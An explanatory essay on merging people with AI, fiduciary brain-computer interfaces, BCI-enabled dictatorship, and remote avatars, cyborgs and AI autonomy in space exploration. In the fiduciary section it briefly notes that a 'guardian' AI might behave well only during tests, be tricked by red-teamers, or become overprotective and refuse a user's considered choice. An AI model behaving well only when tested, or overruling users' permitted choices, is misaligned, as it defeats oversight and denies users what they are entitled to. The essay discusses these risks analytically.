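Even a perfect merger would make only the merged AI safe. A company, government or criminal group could still build a powerful AI without merging it with a person, and a single such system might cause a catastrophe. Merged people would then have to be powerful enough to defend everyone else against it, but their human part might slow them down.

Merging people with AI can't replace other safety measures, although merged people might help develop them. If nobody can stop others from building superhuman AI, as many advocates of merging believe, nobody can stop them from building it without joining it to a person. If governments could require every advanced AI to be joined to a person, they could probably also limit AI in ways that don't require brain surgery.

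### A duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to make the AI in brain-computer interfaces a fiduciary, which must put another person's interests first, as a doctor or lawyer must. The AI and its maker would have three duties. Loyalty would forbid them from favouring advertisers, shareholders or anyone else over the user. Care would require thorough testing, continued monitoring and respect for the user's decisions. Confidentiality would limit who could see the brain data.

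The technical part of the plan uses two models. One decodes the brain signals and proposes an action, and a "guardian" model checks the proposal against written rules before the system acts. If the first model proposed sending brain data to an advertiser, the guardian would block it. Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases, and other specialists would try to trick it.

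A paralysed person might use a robotic arm, for example. The brain begins to prepare a movement before the person is aware of intending it, so a system built only for speed might move the arm too soon. The guardian would let the system use those early signals to get ready, but would not let it move the arm until the person consciously intended the movement. It would also compare the system's predictions with what the person went on to do, and recalibrate the system if the two began to diverge.

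Outside reviewers would audit the guardian, since a company might weaken it to make money. The duties would also be legally binding, and an independent trust could hold the brain data and give the company access only on terms that suited users.

Nobody has yet shown that such a guardian works in a BCI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it might learn to behave well only during tests, or fail when someone impersonates the user. It might also become too protective and refuse a choice the user has thought through. They suggest it should usually warn users or ask them questions instead of overruling them.

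The feedback loop is a harder problem for the guardian. If stimulation changed what the user wanted, their later actions might match the system's predictions, and the guardian would detect no problem. A better check would compare the user's present wishes with those they recorded before using the device, or with their choices after some time without stimulation. Even then, the guardian would have to distinguish manipulation from an ordinary change of mind.

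A device with fiduciary duties to its user would still be considerably better for that user than one that served its maker. It would do less for everyone else, because an AI loyal to its user may help that user harm other people.

### Could implants make a dictatorship permanent?

The person controlling the device might not be the user at all. Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs could help a government to entrench total control:

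1. Totalitarian governments fall mainly through resistance at home or conquest from abroad.
2. Devices that read the brain could expose people who hide their opposition. Devices that stimulate it could punish disloyal thoughts, or prevent the anger behind them.
3. Nuclear weapons could deter invasion, so a government with both technologies might last indefinitely.
4. Democracies would still sometimes collapse into dictatorship, but dictatorships would never become democracies again.
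5. Over time, every country would end up under permanent dictatorship.

The last step follows if the others are true. Suppose that each free country has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year and no dictatorship ever ends. About 61 per cent of the countries that are free today would still be free after a century, and 8 per cent after five centuries. The result depends heavily on the word "never". If dictatorships had even a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming free each year, the share of free countries would eventually settle at

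0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent

That would be a terrible outcome, but not a permanent one for every country.

The second step needs technology far beyond anything available. Existing decoders need a willing user to train them. A government would need cheap devices that could read and write precise thoughts, and would have to implant them in most of the population. People might learn to think about resistance in ways the software failed to detect. The officials who ran the system could also turn against the dictator unless they had implants too, and then someone would have to control those implants. Cameras, phones and AI could give a government much of the surveillance it wanted long before implants could.

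Rafferty considers several defences and trusts none of them fully. Countries could ban non-medical BCIs or make them socially unacceptable, but governments often abandon such protections in a crisis. Companies could offer good headsets that only read the brain, but successful headsets might make people want implants more. Export controls would be difficult because BCIs need no rare material like enriched uranium, and any country could buy a consumer device and copy it. Rebels might disable implants with cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses, but a pulse would also damage other electronics that people depend on.

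These weaknesses make the danger remote but not impossible. The implants that Musk hopes will spread intelligence more widely could also strengthen a government that controlled them. Rafferty thinks countries should act early, because the problem would become harder to solve as more governments came to rely on the technology. A ban on compulsory implants would be a reasonable first step, since patients could still choose to have one.

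## How can people explore another world through a remote avatar?

None of the avatar projects described here began as a response to AI. For those meant for space exploration, the main difficulty is delay. Even at the speed of light, radio signals from Mars take minutes to reach Earth, so a driver on Earth would not see a rover reach the edge of a cliff until after it had gone over.

### Astronauts in orbit and robots on the ground

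Lester, Hodges and Anderson (2017) propose in *Exploration telepresence* that astronauts travel to Mars but stay in orbit. From there they would drive robots on the surface, see through the robots' cameras and pick up rocks with the robotic arms. The robots would respond about as fast as a person can react, so the astronauts could explore as if they were on the surface themselves.

Landing people on Mars is difficult and dangerous. Lester and colleagues say that orbiting it would be "assuredly less expensive", though their two-page article contains no cost estimate. Astronauts in orbit could also switch between robots at many sites, while a crew on the surface would have to work near its base in bulky spacesuits with limited supplies. Robots would be less likely than people to contaminate Mars with microbes from Earth, which matters to scientists looking for life there. *Space Science Opportunities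 Augmented by Exploration Telepresence* (Anderson, Adamo and colleagues, 2020) adds that robots could go to places astronauts could not, such as the surface of Venus or the methane lakes of Saturn's moon Titan.

Lester and colleagues present the plan as a first step towards landing people. They mainly want to improve on current Mars exploration, in which scientists on Earth send instructions to a rover such as Curiosity, wait for the results and then decide what to do next. Each cycle takes about a day, partly because Mars has too few relay satellites to pass messages promptly. More satellites would speed up the work without sending anyone to Mars, but they could not remove the delay caused by distance.

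### The cognitive horizon

How far can an operator be from a robot before the delay gets in the way of their thinking? Lester and Thronson (2011), in *Human Space Exploration and Human Space Flight*, call this limit the cognitive horizon. They find it by multiplying the longest delay that people can work with by the speed of light. A command has to travel to the robot and a picture has to travel back, so the greatest distance between them is half of the result:

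distance = speed of light × two-way delay / 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, and people take about 0.2 seconds to move a hand in response to something they see. If the delay must be no longer than that, the horizon is

300,000 × 0.2 / 2 = 30,000 km

Many tasks tolerate a longer delay. Lester and Thronson report that online games become unpleasant or unplayable at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but trained surgeons can still do precise work at 0.5 seconds. With a half-second limit, the operator can be up to 75,000 kilometres from the avatar. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres from Earth, far beyond either limit.

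A space station could solve this problem at one of two Lagrange points, where a spacecraft can keep its position relative to the Earth and the Moon with little fuel. L1 lies between them, about 61,500 kilometres from the Moon, which gives a two-way delay of

2 × 61,500 / 300,000 = 0.41 seconds

L2 lies beyond the far side of the Moon and has a similar delay. It would suit exploration of the far side, which has no direct radio contact with Earth. Lester and Thronson describe both points as "just inside" the horizon, which is true if the horizon is set at half a second but not if it is set at human reaction time.

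| Operator and robot | Two-way delay | Inside the horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Deimos (a moon of Mars) to Mars | 0.13 s | Yes |
| Earth to a geostationary satellite | 0.24 s | Only with the half-second limit |
| L1 or L2 to the Moon | 0.41 s | Only with the half-second limit |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 s | No |
| Earth to Mars | 5 to 40 minutes | No |

The figures for Mars come from Lester, Hodges and Anderson. Lester and Thronson gave 3 to 22 minutes, which is close to the one-way signal time. None of the figures in the table include delay added by the equipment.

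### What the delay costs

In the early 1960s two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how delay slows people down. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people as they used a remote manipulator for a simple task. Lester and colleagues draw a rule from this research for tasks that need constant correction: delay makes them take longer by a factor of roughly

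delay / reaction time

With a reaction time of 0.26 seconds, controlling a robot on the Moon from Earth gives

2.6 / 0.26 = 10

For Mars, the factor is about 1,200 (300 / 0.26) when the delay is 5 minutes and about 9,000 (2,400 / 0.26) when it is 40 minutes. A job that takes ten minutes in person would take more than an hour and a half when done remotely on the Moon, and between eight days and two months on Mars.

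The reason for the rule becomes clearer if one counts the pauses. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators soon adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made a movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one. The total time is then roughly

T = T₀ + n × L

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, n is the number of waits and L is the length of each delay. If the operator needs to correct the robot once every reaction time r, then n = T₀ / r, and

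T = T₀ × (1 + L / r)

When the delay is much longer than the reaction time, the 1 hardly matters and the rule follows.

So the rule applies to tasks in which the operator has to see the effect of each small movement, such as fitting a connector, freeing a stuck tool or brushing dust off a fragile rock. It greatly overstates the time added to tasks that need few corrections. If a ten-minute drive on the Moon requires only five stops to look around, the 2.6-second round-trip signal delay from Earth adds 13 seconds. Soviet operators drove the Lunokhod rovers across the Moon from Earth in the 1970s.

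The rule is also a poor guide to very short delays, because people do not stop and wait for them. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* found that volunteers in a remote surgery experiment began alternating between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. When they had to keep a steady pace, their accuracy fell sharply and some could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. The delay to the Moon is well below this threshold from L1 (0.41 seconds) but above it from Earth (2.6 seconds).

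Delay may slow scientific fieldwork overall much less than the rule implies. Lester and Thronson cite a comparison by Snook and colleagues, who estimated that a scientist in a spacesuit would work about five times as fast as a robot controlled with a delay of many seconds, and about 25 times as fast as one controlled with the delay between Earth and Mars. These estimates are rough because they assumed a robot that Snook and colleagues expected to exist by 2015. But 25 is so far below 1,200 that most fieldwork probably does not need constant correction.

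### Letting the robot finish the job

Operators can avoid much of the waiting through supervised autonomy, in which a person sets a task and the robot plans and carries out the steps. Lester and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put a particular screw in a particular hole. The operator then waits once for the whole task instead of once for every movement. If a robot on Mars needs 20 minutes to collect a sample by itself and the two-way delay is 40 minutes, scientists on Earth would see the result an hour after sending the command. With constant correction from Earth, a sample that took ten minutes to collect on the spot could take two months.

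In 2013, three astronauts on the International Space Station took turns operating K10, a NASA rover, on an artificial planetary landscape in California. According to *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017), each astronaut worked with it for about two hours. They sent K10 sequences of tasks, followed its progress on a three-dimensional display and stepped in when it needed help. The rover avoided hazards by itself and was in use more than half the time, and all the astronauts' interventions succeeded. The test is good evidence that an astronaut can supervise a rover from orbit, but it did not compare the results with those of a team farther away.

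Supervised autonomy weakens the case for sending astronauts to orbit, because if a robot needs only one instruction an hour, a person on Earth can give it. Lester and colleagues reply that an autonomous robot may miss the surprises that lead to discoveries. A robot sent to fetch one rock might drive past a more unusual one, while a geologist watching in real time would stop to look. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Anderson and colleagues, whose report came out of two workshops that Lester and Hodges also attended, found that researchers had done little to study the scientific advantages of short communication delays. They asked space agencies to pay for field tests.

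### Feeling a rock from orbit

Collecting rocks by direct control is harder than supervising a rover, because the operator has to judge how hard the robot is pushing. Lester and Thronson wrote that people generally considered touch feedback useless with delays of about a second or more. In November 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) carried out the Analog-1 experiment with a delay close to that limit.

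The astronaut Luca Parmitano controlled ESA's Interact rover from the space station while the rover was in a hangar in the Netherlands that engineers had made to look like the Moon. He moved the rover's arm with a device that pushed back against his hand, so he could feel when the arm touched the ground or picked up a rock. ESA's *Astronaut Luca feeling the force, to advance rover control* reports that he drove along narrow paths between three sampling sites while geologists in Germany helped him choose rocks.

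The station was only about 400 kilometres up, but its signals went through satellites in high orbit to Texas and then along a cable under the Atlantic. The two-way delay averaged more than 0.8 seconds, and at least 1 per cent of the data was lost, according to ESA's *Ground-based rover’s touch shared with astronaut in space*. DLR (2019) mentions delays of up to 3 seconds.

Such delays can make touch feedback dangerous. If the arm hits a rock, the astronaut does not feel it at once and may keep pushing. The arm and the controller then get out of step, and the robot can shake violently or damage itself. DLR's engineers prevented this with software that measured how much energy the astronaut put into the controller and never let the robot put out more. When the arm hit a rock, the software slowed it immediately, because pushing the rock would have taken energy that the astronaut had not supplied.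 Once he felt the rock, he could choose to push harder.

Parmitano finished the two-hour test on schedule. He was working in weightlessness, which can make it harder to judge force and movement, so a test with an operator on the ground would have been less convincing. But the trial involved only one astronaut and a rover in a prepared hangar, and it did not measure how much the sense of touch helped him. ESA said that the indoor setting lacked realism and planned a second part on the slopes of Mount Etna, with Parmitano operating the rover from the ground.

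### One astronaut and four robots

DLR and ESA then tested whether one astronaut could direct a team of robots. Their Surface Avatar experiments began in 2022 and ended on 24 July 2025. In the last session, the NASA astronaut Jonny Kim, aboard the space station, commanded four robots on a simulated Martian landscape in Oberpfaffenhofen, Germany. They were the Interact rover, a humanoid called Rollin' Justin, and two four-legged robots, Spot and the smaller Bert. Kim had a joystick, a touch-feedback device and a screen that could switch between a robot's own view and a map of the site.

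Kim told Spot to find sample containers and bring them to a transfer point, which it did by itself. Justin then took them to a lander. Kim guided Justin through part of this task and used ready-made commands for the rest. Meanwhile, he could turn to other work. He also used Interact to carry Bert to a cave, move a boulder out of the way and lower Bert to the ground.

The team in Germany had secretly jammed one of Bert's legs to see how Kim would deal with an unexpected fault. He had the robot try different ways of walking and rated each one until it found a way to walk on three legs. He then steered it through the cave with the joystick, watching through its camera. According to DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025), he finished every task, including optional ones, in two and a half hours. Before the session, a chatbot that DLR had trained for the experiment had answered his questions about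 the robots and controls.

Surface Avatar lets astronauts combine direct control with delegation. Kim delegated routine fetching and took over where the ground was unfamiliar. ESA says the sessions helped identify which tasks astronauts prefer to control themselves and which they can safely hand over. This division will probably change as the robots improve. Earlier sessions required full remote control, but by 2025 the robots could work more independently. The astronaut's role was becoming less like inhabiting a robot's body and more like managing a team, which is easier to do from far away.

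### The avatar prize

All Nippon Airways put $22 million into sponsoring the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, the largest competition to build avatars, which had a $10 million prize fund. The organisers sought robots that could let people experience being somewhere without travelling there. They also hoped doctors and rescue workers could use avatars to bring their skills quickly to places that needed them.

The final of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE took place in Long Beach, California, in November 2022, with 17 teams. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023) explains that judges operated the robots, rather than the teams that had built them. Each judge had 45 minutes to learn a system and 25 minutes to complete ten tasks in order, on a course that resembled another planet. The tasks included reporting to a mission commander, flipping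 a switch, telling a full canister from empty ones by its weight, undoing a screw with a power drill, and finding a rough stone by touch alone. A robot could score one point for each task, and up to five more for how present the operator seemed and felt and how easy the system was to use.

Four teams completed all ten tasks. The winner, NimbRo from the University of Bonn, took 5 minutes and 50 seconds, about 35 seconds a task. Behnke and colleagues consider that not much slower than a person doing the tasks directly, though Behnke leads the laboratory that built the robot. NimbRo's operator wore a virtual-reality headset and motorised gloves, and steered with one foot. The second-place team used ordinary virtual-reality controllers with added vibration and took about five minutes longer.

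Most robots did much worse on the harder tasks. The best 12 teams completed the first four tasks in every run, but used the drill successfully in only 42 per cent of runs and retrieved the rough stone in 25 per cent. This was partly because they ran out of time. When they attempted these tasks, they succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the drill and 60 per cent with the stone. The robots were also unreliable. In almost a third of runs, the robot took a long time to start moving, and network faults were the most common cause of failure.

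The ANA Avatar XPRIZE contest shows that someone new to an avatar can learn to do fairly delicate work through it in under an hour. It is weaker evidence for space exploration, because the operators were in the same building as the robots. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) explains that commands travelled through the building's network and then over a wireless link, so operators didn't face a long-distance delay.

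### What a test on Earth cannot show

Engineers can add any delay to a test on Earth, and Parmitano's link was slower than one from Deimos to the surface of Mars would be. Gravity is harder to imitate. Mars has a little over a third of Earth's gravity and the Moon about a sixth, which changes how well wheels grip and how hard an arm can push before the robot slides. Engineers can test parts in vacuum, cold and artificial dust, but they can't fully reproduce months of exposure to all of these together.

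Repairs would also be harder on Mars. Someone can reconnect a loose cable in a hangar, but a robot on Mars would have to do without the disconnected part or wait for another robot to fix it. The failures in Long Beach happened during runs of less than half an hour, while a Mars mission would need its robots to last for months or years. The astronauts would also have spent months in deep space before they began operating the robots, far from help and exposed to more radiation than a space station crew, and short sessions can't show how well they would work after that.

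A mock landscape can't show whether telepresence leads to more discoveries, because the people who built it know what is there. Researchers could test this on Earth by sending robots to natural sites the operators have never seen. One group could control the robots with almost no delay, while another used supervised autonomy with the communication delay between Earth and Mars. Independent geologists could then judge what each group found. Lester and colleagues recommended experiments of this general kind in 2017. If the group with the long delay did well, that would be a strong reason to keep the operators on Earth.

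### Japan's plan for ten avatars each

Japan's government wants avatars mainly for work on Earth. Its Moonshot Goal 1 aims to free people from the "limitations of body, brain, space, and time" by 2050. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which runs the programme, says in *Moonshot Goal 1* that low birth rates and an ageing population are raising fears of labour shortages. Avatars could let older people, carers and people with disabilities work from home. JST's *Vision of Society in 2050* also describes a future in which more than a thousand avatars work at a disaster site.

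According to the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1*, by 2030 one person should be able to operate more than ten avatars for a single task "at the same speed and accuracy as one avatar". JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標1）* (2026), a review of the programme's first five years, reports that one person has operated up to 20 avatars at once, and that one person operated ten in a shopping centre in Dubai. But the review does not compare speed and accuracy with those of a person operating one avatar, so it does not show that the programme has met the target.

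An operator with 20 avatars has an average of three minutes an hour for each:

60 / 20 = 3 minutes

Software must therefore control the avatars most of the time, unless they are mostly idle. This is easier when the avatars greet customers and answer questions, as many in the Japanese trials did, than when they handle objects. A robot can wait for its operator during a conversation, but it may drop something if nobody is paying attention while it carries a tray.

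The outside reviewers gave the programme the top grade, S, after it met all its goals for 2025. At the Osaka Expo that year, its system ran avatars for 12 hours a day over 184 days. But they thought the plans for many people to control many avatars together were still incomplete and needed new staff. They also asked the programme to explain more clearly how it would raise productivity, which is a significant gap for a project meant to relieve labour shortages. The government spent about 28 billion yen on the project's research contracts over five years.

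Remote avatars have so far succeeded most clearly in giving people access to work. At a café in Tokyo, people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots that they control from elsewhere. This is valuable to them even if the robots are no faster than a waiter. More than 100 people were working this way in September 2025, and some had operated as many as five robots at once.

### Itskov's missed dates

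Dmitry Itskov's plan to help people escape death by moving their minds into artificial bodies also began with avatars. The roadmap of his 2045 Initiative treated a remote robot as the first step:

- Between 2015 and 2020, people would control a robotic body through a BCI.
- Between 2020 and 2025, a life-support system would keep a human brain alive and connect it to a robot.
- Between 2030 and 2035, scientists would model a person's brain and consciousness in a computer and transfer the person into an artificial body.

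Researchers had connected brain-computer interfaces to robotic arms by 2020, but nobody had a full robotic body to use as their own. The date for moving a living brain into a robot has also passed without anyone coming close. The last step would need whole brain emulation, which scientists have not fully achieved even for a fly. These failures are a good reason to distrust the later dates, since each stage is much harder than the one before, but they don't show that the technology is impossible.

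People have controlled simpler avatars with BCIs. JST reports that a person with ALS used electrodes inside the skull to make a robotic arm grasp and move objects, and to write short sentences that software turned into natural conversation. JST expected clinical trials to begin in the 2025 financial year. Visitors to the Osaka Expo could try moving an avatar with EEG. One of Neuralink's participants has fed himself with a robotic arm.

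These are real gains in independence for people who cannot move, but they are still far from what NimbRo's operator did in Long Beach. Using hands, feet and head, one person drove the robot, looked around, used its two arms and felt the texture of a stone. The astronauts also used their hands. A healthy explorer would have little reason to use a BCI until it gave better control than body movements do, and even a perfect BCI could not shorten the time a signal takes to reach Mars.

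## Should space be explored by people, avatars, altered humans or autonomous machines?

Space agencies can land people on other worlds, keep them in orbit to operate avatars on the surface, alter people to suit space, or build machines that need little human help. Each option does well on some measures and badly on others.

| | People on the surface | People in orbit with avatars | Altered humans | Autonomous machines |
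|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high | High, but no landing | Unknown | Lowest |
| Risk to life | Flight, landing and surface work | Flight and months of radiation | The same as for other crews, plus the alteration | None |
| Speed of scientific work | Fast, for limited hours | Fast if the robots are dexterous | Unknown | Slow but improving |
| Contamination | Hard to prevent | Low if the robots are sterile | Hard to prevent | Low if the machines are sterile |
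| What people experience | Being there, for a few | Seeing and feeling through a robot | Being there in a changed body | Pictures and data, for everyone |

The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, cost about $2.7 billion to build, launch and run for its planned mission. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four launches in Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, would cost $4.1 billion.

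Keeping astronauts in orbit instead of landing them removes only some of the danger. Two of the space shuttle's 135 flights killed everyone aboard, 14 people in all. Radiation measurements from the Curiosity rover's flight to Mars implied that a crew would receive about 0.66 sieverts on the round trip even if it never landed, slightly above NASA's career limit of 0.6.

Avatars have a clearer advantage in avoiding contamination. People carry vast numbers of microbes, and spacesuits leak. In *Next Frontier in Planetary Geological Reconnaissance* (2021), Anderson, Adamo and colleagues argue that sterile robots could examine Martian ice caps or salty groundwater, where life might exist, while their operators stayed in orbit. If astronauts went there and found microbes, they might struggle to show that they had not brought them.

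### The case for landing a crew

Steve Squyres, who led the science team for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers, said the rovers took a day to do what a skilled field geologist could do in minutes, according to The Space Review's *Human spaceflight, and the reason for (almost) being there*. A geologist can break a rock, look at the fresh surface through a hand lens and decide at once where to go next. Anderson and colleagues recall that scientists spent 88 days trying to work out the geological history of the Mars Pathfinder landing site, and think a geologist with a hammer and lens could have produced a hypothesis in a few days.

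There is a similar gap in driving distance. The last two Apollo astronauts drove 35.7 kilometres in three days in December 1972. Perseverance took five and a half years to drive 45.22 kilometres, a record set in October 2026, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). That is about 12 kilometres a day for the astronauts and 23 metres for the rover. But Perseverance spends many days studying rocks without moving, so distance exaggerates the difference in scientific work. The six Apollo landings also brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, compared with about 4 kilograms from all the robotic missions to the Moon.

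The best-known field tests took place in July 2002 at Haughton Crater in the Canadian Arctic, where researchers compared geologists in mock spacesuits with a simulated rover. Snook and colleagues used this work to estimate that a scientist in a spacesuit would be about 25 times as fast as a robot controlled from Earth. The estimate depends on a guess about future robots and on tests now more than 20 years old, and the Arctic site did not expose anyone to the radiation or low gravity of space.

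The estimate also measures work per day, while governments have to think about work per dollar. Suppose that four astronauts spend 500 days on Mars and each works 25 times as fast as a rover. Together they do as much as one rover would in

4 × 500 × 25 = 50,000 days

or 137 years. About 27 rovers working for five years each could match that, at a total cost of $74 billion if each cost as much as Perseverance. In 2019 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the US government, estimated that sending a crew to orbit Mars without landing would cost about $120 billion. On these assumptions, rovers are better value than either kind of crew. The calculation is generous to the astronauts, who would spend many days on maintenance, but it ignores jobs that rovers can't yet do at all, such as drilling deep wells.

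Anderson and colleagues instead compare astronauts in spacesuits with the same astronauts operating robots. Work in a spacesuit takes hours of preparation and uses up limited supplies, so they expect it to fill less than 10 hours a day. A crew working in shifts from a pressurised cabin could operate robots day and night. This is a good reason for any crew to bring avatars. The crew would not need to stay in orbit, because a cabin on the surface would work as well for operating nearby robots.

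### The first cyborgs

In *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), the paper that coined the word "cyborg", Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline proposed changing the astronaut instead of the equipment. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water with it to live on land, and warned that "the bubble all too easily bursts". A sufficiently clever fish, they argued, would redesign its body to breathe air.

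The body regulates its temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry without conscious attention. Clynes and Kline wanted a cyborg's added devices to work the same way, because an astronaut who had to keep adjusting machines to stay alive would become a slave to them. They aimed to leave people "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

They had a suitable device to start from. A capsule designed by S. Rose used osmotic pressure to release a drug slowly under the skin, as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. By itself it could not respond to changes in the body, so Clynes and Kline proposed connecting it to a sensor. Their example was blood pressure:

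1. A sensor measures the astronaut's systolic pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat.
2. A controller compares it with a reference value suited to conditions in space.
3. If the pressure is too high, the pump releases a drug that widens the blood vessels. If it is too low, the pump releases an adrenaline-like drug that raises it.
4. The sensor measures the result, and the controller adjusts the dose.

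In its simplest form, the rule for high pressure would be

dose = K × (measured pressure − reference pressure)

where K sets how strongly the pump responds. With a reference of 120 and a K of 0.1, a reading of 140 would produce a dose of 2 units a minute. Once the pressure had fallen to 125, the dose would be 0.5. If K were too large, the pump would deliver too much before the drug had time to act, and the pressure would swing too low. Clynes and Kline also admitted that someone would first have to find out what the best blood pressure in space was.

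Medicine has since built several such loops. The closest is for diabetes, where the FDA approved a system in 2016 that measures glucose every few minutes with a sensor under the skin and adjusts the insulin with a pump, although users still had to enter their meals. Many pacemakers sense movement or breathing and speed up the heart to match. Doctors have used machines to control blood pressure drugs automatically in hospitals, but most people with high blood pressure take tablets. Osmotic implants also reached patients, including one approved in 2000 that released a prostate cancer drug for a year.

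The more ambitious ideas have failed or remain untested. Clynes and Kline thought drugs could keep astronauts alert for weeks on a few hours of sleep a day, but no drug has removed the need for sleep. They also wanted to cool astronauts into something like hibernation, because each person would otherwise use 10 pounds of food, water and oxygen a day, or about 1.7 tonnes a year. Doctors cool some patients after cardiac arrest, but only by a few degrees and usually for about a day.

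"Cyborgs and Space" (1960) gave this advice on breathing in space: "Don't breathe!" It proposed an implanted device that would split carbon dioxide and return the oxygen to the blood, making the lungs unnecessary. Nobody has built one. The Perseverance rover carried a machine that extracted oxygen from the carbon dioxide in Martian air, but it was the size of a car battery and at best made about a third of the oxygen one astronaut needs.

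The successful devices mostly control one measurable quantity with one drug or electrical signal. Replacing a whole organ, or the atmosphere, is much harder. Engineers found it easier to improve the sealed cabins that astronauts still travel in 66 years later.

Some researchers want to connect astronauts' brains to their equipment. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Interstellar Brain-Computer Interfaces* suggests that BCIs could let astronauts control robots and help software track their attention and workload. The researchers have designed computing hardware to run BCIs and AI models in space but report no results from astronauts. For healthy astronauts, monitoring seems more useful than robot control, since a warning that an operator was losing concentration could prevent an accident.

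### "The End of Astronauts"

The astronomers Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees think governments should stop paying for people to explore space. In their 2022 book *The End of Astronauts*, they argue that robots can do most of the scientific work at much lower cost and without risking lives. Robots also improve with each generation, while people still need the same air, food and protection as they did in 1961. Goldsmith and Rees would let private adventurers go at their own expense if they accepted the danger.

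The case is strong if the purpose is science, but it assumes that money saved on astronauts would go to robots, and a legislature might spend it on something else. Private expeditions would also not solve the contamination problem. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their citizens do in space and requires them to avoid harmful contamination, so a government could not leave the matter entirely to the adventurers.

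Rees does expect some of those adventurers to settle on Mars. They would be badly suited to living there and largely beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, so they would have the motive and the freedom to alter themselves with genetic and cyborg technology. Within a few centuries their descendants might be a new species. Rees thinks electronic minds would travel furthest, because they would need no atmosphere and could wait out a journey of thousands of years. Clynes and Kline had imagined cyborgs making voyages that long.

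Rees is speculating about the distant future, but his reasoning about motive is sound, because people on Earth can live well without redesigning their bodies and settlers on Mars might not be able to. However, settlers would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, which would give governments more control over them than Rees allows for. If he is right about electronic minds, the travellers who reached other stars might have no more connection to humanity than an AI built from scratch.

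### How much rovers decide for themselves

Perseverance has driven more than 90 per cent of its distance with AutoNav, software that examines the ground ahead and steers around obstacles. Spirit and Opportunity used an earlier version for about 5 per cent of their distance. Perseverance can plan its route while moving and has covered as much as 412 metres in a day. Mark Maimone of its operations team told collectSPACE that the rover can now also check its position against orbital maps during a drive.

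The Perseverance rover has scheduled much of its own work since 5 October 2023 (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). Before then, people on Earth fixed the time of each activity in advance. They allowed extra time and energy in case something ran over, and much of that was wasted. The new software, called On Board Planner, checks current conditions and how long each activity took, then rearranges the remaining activities. It raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). The gain is useful but would only reduce a 25-fold human advantage to about 23-fold.

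People still decide which activities are worth doing, and On Board Planner schedules them. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had carried out more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days, all requested by scientists and engineers.

AI played a larger part in choosing the route for two drives in December 2025. Human planners normally study images and mark waypoints, no more than about 100 metres apart, for the Perseverance rover to follow. For these drives, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave the job to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude identified boulders, bedrock and sand ripples in orbital images, combined this information with slope data, and wrote the driving commands. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables. The rover then drove 210 metres on 8 December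 and 246 metres on 10 December.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) slightly overstates Claude's independence by describing the route as planned without input from human route planners. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers made minor changes to the route, including one because pictures from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow passage more clearly. Engineers estimated that Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route, but two successful drives are not enough to confirm that. Ten months later, Verma wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) that her team at JPL was still exploring generative AI for route planning.

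### Is a nearby operator still needed?

Claude did its planning on Earth, so it saved people time but did not shorten the wait for a signal. A rover without a nearby operator needs to make good decisions using its own computer, but chips built to survive radiation are far slower than those that run large AI models. Perseverance's main processor is roughly as fast as a desktop computer from the late 1990s.

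Rovers already drive and take routine samples without anyone nearby. The case for telepresence is stronger when something unexpected happens. Anderson and colleagues mention landslides, dust devils and dark streaks that may form on Martian slopes within minutes. An operator in orbit could send a robot to look before the evidence disappeared.

Software can already pick out some of the interesting rocks that a rover might otherwise drive past. Since 2016 the Curiosity rover has used a program called AEGIS to choose rocks for its laser to analyse. In an early evaluation, AEGIS picked the kind of rock that scientists wanted 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 24 per cent without it. But the scientists had specified what AEGIS should look for, and a geologist might stop for something that nobody had thought to describe. It isn't yet clear whether newer AI could do that on Mars.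 If it could, a nearby operator might become unnecessary well before any crew gets there. Delicate repairs may need people for longer, because automating them also requires better robot hands.

Advocates of telepresence had hoped to use Gateway, a planned space station in orbit around the Moon, because astronauts there could have controlled robots on the Moon with much less delay than from Earth. In March 2026 NASA paused Gateway in favour of a lunar surface base with a budget of $20 billion over seven years, according to Mediafax's *NASA schimbă radical programul Artemis*. In June, Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026) reported that the European Space Agency planned to continue its own work on the station. By August, 24 Канал's *Друге життя Gateway* described Gateway as cancelled and reported that the contractor for its living quarters was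 adapting the technology for the lunar surface.

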